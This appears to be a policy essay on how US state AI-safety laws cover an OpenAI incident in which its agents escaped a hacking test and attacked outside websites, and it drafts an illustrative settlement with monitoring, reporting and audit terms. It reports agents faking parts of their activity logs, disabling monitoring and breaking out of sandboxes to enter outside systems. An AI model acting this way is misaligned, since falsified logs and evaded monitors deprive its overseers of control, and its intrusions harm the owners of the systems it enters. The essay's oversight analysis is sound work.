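State officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It "did not meet the threshold", said Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The Hugging Face attack physically injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Snow was right about these three.

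The fourth is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The state could have argued that the July incident qualified because some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI would have answered that faked logs in a failed test environment do not materially increase the risk of 50 deaths.

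Under the officials' interpretation, a developer can lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report it to the state, as long as nobody gets hurt. Legislators deliberately chose this limit when they weakened an earlier version of the bill so that companies had to report hacking only if it caused physical harm. The emergency services office defends the limit by saying that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That concern is reasonable, since many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to notice.

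A lower threshold would have changed little in July, because OpenAI went public a day after it traced the attack to its own agents. It would have mattered more for incidents that OpenAI did not announce. In one such case, Mission Local reports, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and the public learned of it from Reuters in September. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the July attack, but European rules don't require an independent investigation either.

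SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July attack. OpenAI now wants the state to expand SB 53's safeguards, including with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to two August reports, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

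In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order binds agencies, not companies, and Newsom's successor can drop it after he leaves office in January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 was much tougher, allowing fines of $30 million for repeat offenses and requiring reports even when there was only a potential for serious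 harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, so an attack like July's might fall below New York's threshold too.

Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

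That goes well beyond self-reporting, but two problems seen elsewhere could limit its value. According to Faegre Drinker, the auditor checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. And if developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same power over them that Gujarat's factories had over theirs. Illinois residents also won't see the first audit result until 2028.

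A settlement between California and OpenAI could add most in the last column below.

| | Main duty | Who checks | Sanction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memorandum with California, 2025 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; a nonprofit committee can halt releases | The attorney general, through meetings and notices | A court order, with no set penalty | No rules on testing or reporting incidents, and no monitor |
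| White House Joint Commitment, 2026 | Internal controls, outside assessment and a board committee | Outside assessors, on terms not yet fixed | None, beyond a possible deception claim | No deadlines, and wording too general to break clearly |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The emergency services office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies write their own frameworks, and most losses of control go unreported |
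| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State regulators | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No outside audit, and probably a similar reporting threshold |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and pass an annual outside audit from 2028 | Independent auditors | Civil penalties | Auditors test a company against its own promises |

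## A settlement drafted for a frontier AI developer

As of early December 2026, neither California nor OpenAI appears to have publicly mentioned settlement talks. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta was still arguing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has not ruled out a deal, and its spokesperson told Boone that the company would keep talking to Bonta's office to "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

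The complaint contains many demands that the two sides could negotiate over. Besides the court orders, profits and penalties already described, Bonta wants legal fees and repayment of money gained unfairly, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The $2,500 penalty applies to each defendant, and Bonta sued both the company and the nonprofit that controls it, so the total could be twice the sums given earlier, or between $400,000 and $88 million.

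Vinyas finds the requested injunction "somewhat underspecified" compared with other states' demands, which range from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on testing or developing new models until outsiders verify the safeguards. The vagueness may help Bonta negotiate because it does not commit him to any one remedy.

### The Meta judgment as a template

Attorneys general were comparing AI companies with Meta on the day Meta settled. Colorado's Phil Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", and Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected AI companies to face mounting pressure. The Alabama Attorney General's Office mentioned a new investigation into how OpenAI's model came to hack another company in its announcement of the Meta deal. When eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October, Bernard and Hendrix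 thought the Meta settlement "may have only whetted the appetite" of state attorneys general, and noted that many of the new claims resembled those against Meta.

Others doubt that the Meta deal did enough. Two months after it, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. The advocacy group EPIC, in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), wants action on the data practices it blames for the harm. Calvert is more forgiving because a settlement is a compromise, which advocacy groups seldom like.

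Nearly all of these comments are about children, and no attorney general appears to have proposed the Meta terms for a case about testing. Those terms would suit the eight states' cases much better than Bonta's, because outsiders cannot see into OpenAI's sandboxes. California could usefully borrow the consent judgment, the successor clause, and the ban on misleading statements that OPB reported, but it should not borrow the release of unknown claims or Meta's say in choosing its own auditor.

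### An illustrative judgment

The terms below are illustrative, and nobody involved in the case has proposed them. The dollar figures are guesses that a real negotiator would replace. A "covered model" means one that OpenAI's own tests rate as high-risk for hacking.

The San Francisco Superior Court enters this settlement as a judgment that lasts ten years. OpenAI admits no liability but signs an agreed account of the July attack. After six years, it may ask the court to end the judgment if it has passed every audit in the previous three years.

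A judgment is harder to abandon than the other forms of settlement, and a ten-year term matches Meta's. The benefits of monitors may fade when they leave, so a three-year monitorship would be risky. The chance of an early exit gives OpenAI a reason to do well in the fourth and fifth years. The agreed account is modeled on the best feature of a deferred prosecution agreement.

> California releases only its civil claims over the incidents listed in Schedule A. OpenAI's chief executive certifies, under penalty of perjury, that the schedule includes every loss of control that a thorough search of the company's logs found. If OpenAI hid an important fact about an incident, the release does not cover that incident.

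California should give up this term last. The public may still not know about most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes a summary of the complaint that puts the number OpenAI had publicly reported at 27, but a chatbot wrote the summary, so the figure is unconfirmed. Under this wording, OpenAI gets the widest release by disclosing everything.

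The certificate gives state prosecutors an ordinary crime to charge if the company lies, which they now lack, and nobody would have to argue about what an AI agent intended. The judgment should also suspend the four-year time limit on claims under the competition statute. Otherwise, OpenAI could hide a 2026 incident until 2031 and then argue that the state had sued too late.

> Before OpenAI tests or trains a covered model on hacking with reduced safeguards, engineers who did not build the test environment spend at least five days trying to escape it. Any service that an agent can write to counts as part of the environment. OpenAI repeats the exercise after every significant change, including a rebuild after a crash.

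At his press conference, Bonta summarized the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The draft turns that into steps an engineer can follow. Its wording about services and crashes comes from the agents' message board, which came back after staff rebuilt the package store.

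> OpenAI monitors every training run, evaluation and internal use of a covered model as it happens. The monitoring tool may be an AI system, but its alerts go to a person who can stop the run, and staff read a random sample of the logs each week.

According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or restrain the models through written instructions. Software has to do most of the monitoring, but OpenAI's agents have disabled monitoring before, so a person has to notice when the alerts stop. OpenAI could hardly call this duty unreasonable, since Bonta alleges that its own Preparedness Framework already calls for continuous monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked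 websites* (2026) lists the failure to monitor continuously among his allegations.

> If an agent reaches the internet or an outside system without permission, OpenAI tells the attorney general within three days, and tells the owner of any system the agent entered. The three days start when any employee or monitoring tool first detects the activity. OpenAI reports smaller escapes once a month.

New York's law will also allow about three days, but only for much more serious events. When the clock starts matters more than how long it runs. Under this term, Bonta would have heard by early June about the internet access that staff noticed in May. A clock that started when OpenAI's leaders understood the problem would not have helped.

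> The attorney general keeps a list of qualified auditors and assigns one at random every two years. OpenAI pays the fees in advance into an account that the court controls, and may object to an auditor only for a conflict of interest. A second firm repeats a fifth of the auditor's tests without warning. The auditor's findings are admissible in court.

The model is the Gujarat experiment. The list of auditors is a weakness because it might contain only four or five names in 2027. The obvious candidates are the research groups already examining OpenAI from the inside, at OpenAI's invitation. The state could ask them to end that arrangement before joining the list.

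> OpenAI owes $500,000 for each of the first 30 days of a breach and $1 million for each day after that. The rates double if OpenAI hid the breach, and double again for a second breach within three years.

A lab that left a hole in a sandbox for a year would owe $15 million for the first 30 days and $335 million for the other 335, or $350 million in all. That is slightly more than the $333 million needed in the earlier example of a lab with a monitor. The rates start low so that a lab that fixes an honest mistake in two days owes $1 million and is still willing to report the next one.

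> If an agent breaks into an outside system or disables its monitoring, OpenAI stops all hacking tests of covered models with reduced safeguards until the auditor confirms the repair. If OpenAI hid the incident, the halt lasts at least 90 days. OpenAI may ask the court to lift it at any time.

The halt starts automatically, so it does not depend on an attorney general being willing to fight for it. It is far narrower than the stop on model development that some other states want. ChatGPT and ordinary training would continue. OpenAI has already shown that it can stop for several days, because by Bonta's account it paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

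The prospect of a halt could well lead staff to keep quiet about incidents. The 90-day minimum for hidden incidents is meant to make hiding one worse than reporting it, but a team that thinks nobody will ever find out may still stay quiet.

> Each January the auditor proposes changes to the technical standards and tests. They take effect after 30 days unless OpenAI persuades the court that they are unreasonable or go beyond the purpose of this judgment.

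Boone says OpenAI published research in November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that is right, a standard written in 2027 would protect people less each year even if OpenAI fully met it. The limit to the judgment's purpose is meant to reassure the judge as much as OpenAI, since courts dislike giving an auditor the power to write law.

> These duties bind anyone who takes control of OpenAI and any contractor that tests a covered model for it. OpenAI may transfer a covered model only to a buyer that has agreed in court to this judgment.

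A buyer of one model would otherwise get the dangerous part of the company without the rules.

> OpenAI pays $88 million in penalties, compensates the owners of systems that its agents entered, and pays $10 million a year for engineers in the attorney general's office.

The money is the least important part of the settlement. Bonta argues in his complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments, and compensation addresses that concern more directly than a fine does.

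### An incident that OpenAI hid

Suppose this judgment takes effect in March 2027. On 10 November an agent escapes a hacking test and uses a stolen password to copy files from a small payroll company in Fresno. An engineer closes the hole that evening, and the team decides to tell nobody. On 10 June 2028, in the judgment's second year, the auditor finds network traffic that matches no reported incident.

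Suppose instead that OpenAI had signed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with federal prosecutors, or that it had settled with California in an ordinary contract and the state had dropped its suit.

| | The draft judgment | A federal DPA | A contract with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the escape comes to light | The auditor's records | A monitor, if there is one, or a whistleblower | A whistleblower or the victim |
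| Who can act on the breach | The attorney general, before the same judge | The Justice Department | The attorney general, probably in a new lawsuit |
| What they must show | That OpenAI missed the deadline | Whatever satisfies the department | A breach, and a loss or a valid penalty clause |
| Likely sum | About $390 million | Whatever the department negotiates | Little, unless the contract fixed a sum |
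| Effect on hacking tests | A halt of at least 90 days | None, unless the agreement provides for one | None, without a further court order |

Under the judgment, the report was due on 13 November 2027, so it was 210 days late. The penalty is $15 million for the first 30 days and $180 million for the next 180, and the total doubles to $390 million because OpenAI hid the breach. OpenAI would dispute who knew what, and a judge might reduce the penalty. But the state would not need to prove that the escape was a nuisance, or that anyone at OpenAI was careless. It could also bring a new claim for the break-in, because the escape is not in Schedule A.

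The DPA carries the most serious threat, but California has no way to use it. Federal prosecutors could have signed the agreement only if they had a chargeable crime, such as a lie to federal officials. In June 2028 they could put OpenAI on trial for that lie, using its signed confession. A trial would be an extreme response to stolen payroll files, so they might prefer to extend the agreement by a year or do nothing. California could send them the evidence and wait. It could also sue under state law, which the DPA would not have affected, but it would have to start from the beginning.

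If the settlement were only a contract, Bonta's office would again be sending subpoenas to a company that has reasons to answer slowly, as it was in September 2026. The payroll company could sue for what it lost in the break-in, but the state lost almost nothing it could measure in money. A careful lawyer could improve the contract by having the court keep jurisdiction and by specifying penalties, but it would then have most of the features of a consent judgment.

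### Objections to the draft

Bonta's office has many more lawyers than engineers, so it may not understand what the auditor tells it. The draft is meant to give lawyers things they can check, such as whether a report arrived within three days or whether the lab caught 190 of 200 staged escapes. The engineers that OpenAI pays for would handle the rest. This is a reasonable approach to routine enforcement. It is weaker when the auditor and OpenAI's staff disagree about whether a repair is good enough, because a few state employees would be judging an argument between better-paid specialists, and a judge with no technical training would make the final decision.

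OpenAI would object that auditors leak confidential information, and foreign spies would probably find an audit firm easier to break into than a lab. Keeping the sensitive work on OpenAI's premises would remove most of this risk, and the auditor can send the state its findings without the raw material. OpenAI already gives outside groups access, so it can't claim that any access is intolerable.

Publication is harder because a detailed public account of how an agent escaped could end up in later models' training data and teach them the method. The court could seal the technical details until OpenAI and other developers had fixed the flaw. But no wording in a judgment fully solves the problem, because old flaws tend to come back in new systems and other engineers can't learn from a sealed report.

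The draft would also leave OpenAI's rivals free to test as they liked. Meta raised the same problem with its own settlement, saying that the protections would be "truly effective" only if its competitors adopted them. Other attorneys general have their own reasons to act, which partly answers this objection. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites an Anthropic model that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, and an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. A win in that suit could bring all five defendants under similar terms. California could also make a few extra duties depend on what rivals do, as the Meta deal does.

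That still leaves developers outside the United States, and I do not think a state judgment has any adequate answer to them.

Only Congress could bind every American lab at once, and Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill has not passed even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. A 90-day halt in 2028 might give a less careful company a three-month advantage. The halt is narrow, which limits that advantage but does not remove it.

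OpenAI may have little reason to sign. The fixed penalties it faces are small for a company of its size, the nuisance theory is new, and delay favors the defendant. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, expected the suit to move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that lasts until trial. Meta settled only in the second week of a trial, and only after a jury in New Mexico had found against it. After the New Mexico verdict, the state's attorney general promised to seek further penalties and court-ordered changes, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

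OpenAI has reasons to settle earlier. It wants to sell shares, and investors dislike an open-ended claim on a company's profits. It has asked California to write independent audits and shutdown controls into law, so refusing them in a settlement would look odd. The draft also offers a release for more than 80 incidents without an admission of liability. If that isn't enough, Bonta should concede money first, starting with the $88 million and then the daily rates. He should not concede the list of incidents or the auditor's access. If OpenAI still refused, the state would have to try the case, and a draft this demanding makes a trial more likely.

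The last objection is that a trial might be better for everyone except the two parties. Witnesses would testify under oath and face cross-examination, and appeals courts would eventually decide whether nuisance law covers a lab's experiments, which every other state could use. Zico Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit is a small example of what a trial can bring out.

Nothing in the draft can replace a ruling on the law, but the tobacco settlement suggests a partial remedy. That settlement required cigarette makers to put internal documents from the litigation on public websites, and researchers have used them ever since. California could ask for a similar archive, with the dangerous technical details removed. But the archive could hold only what the state has already obtained, which by Bonta's account is very little, so it would be nearly empty if the settlement were signed in early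 2027. California would do better to get the documents first and negotiate afterwards, even if that delays a settlement by a year.
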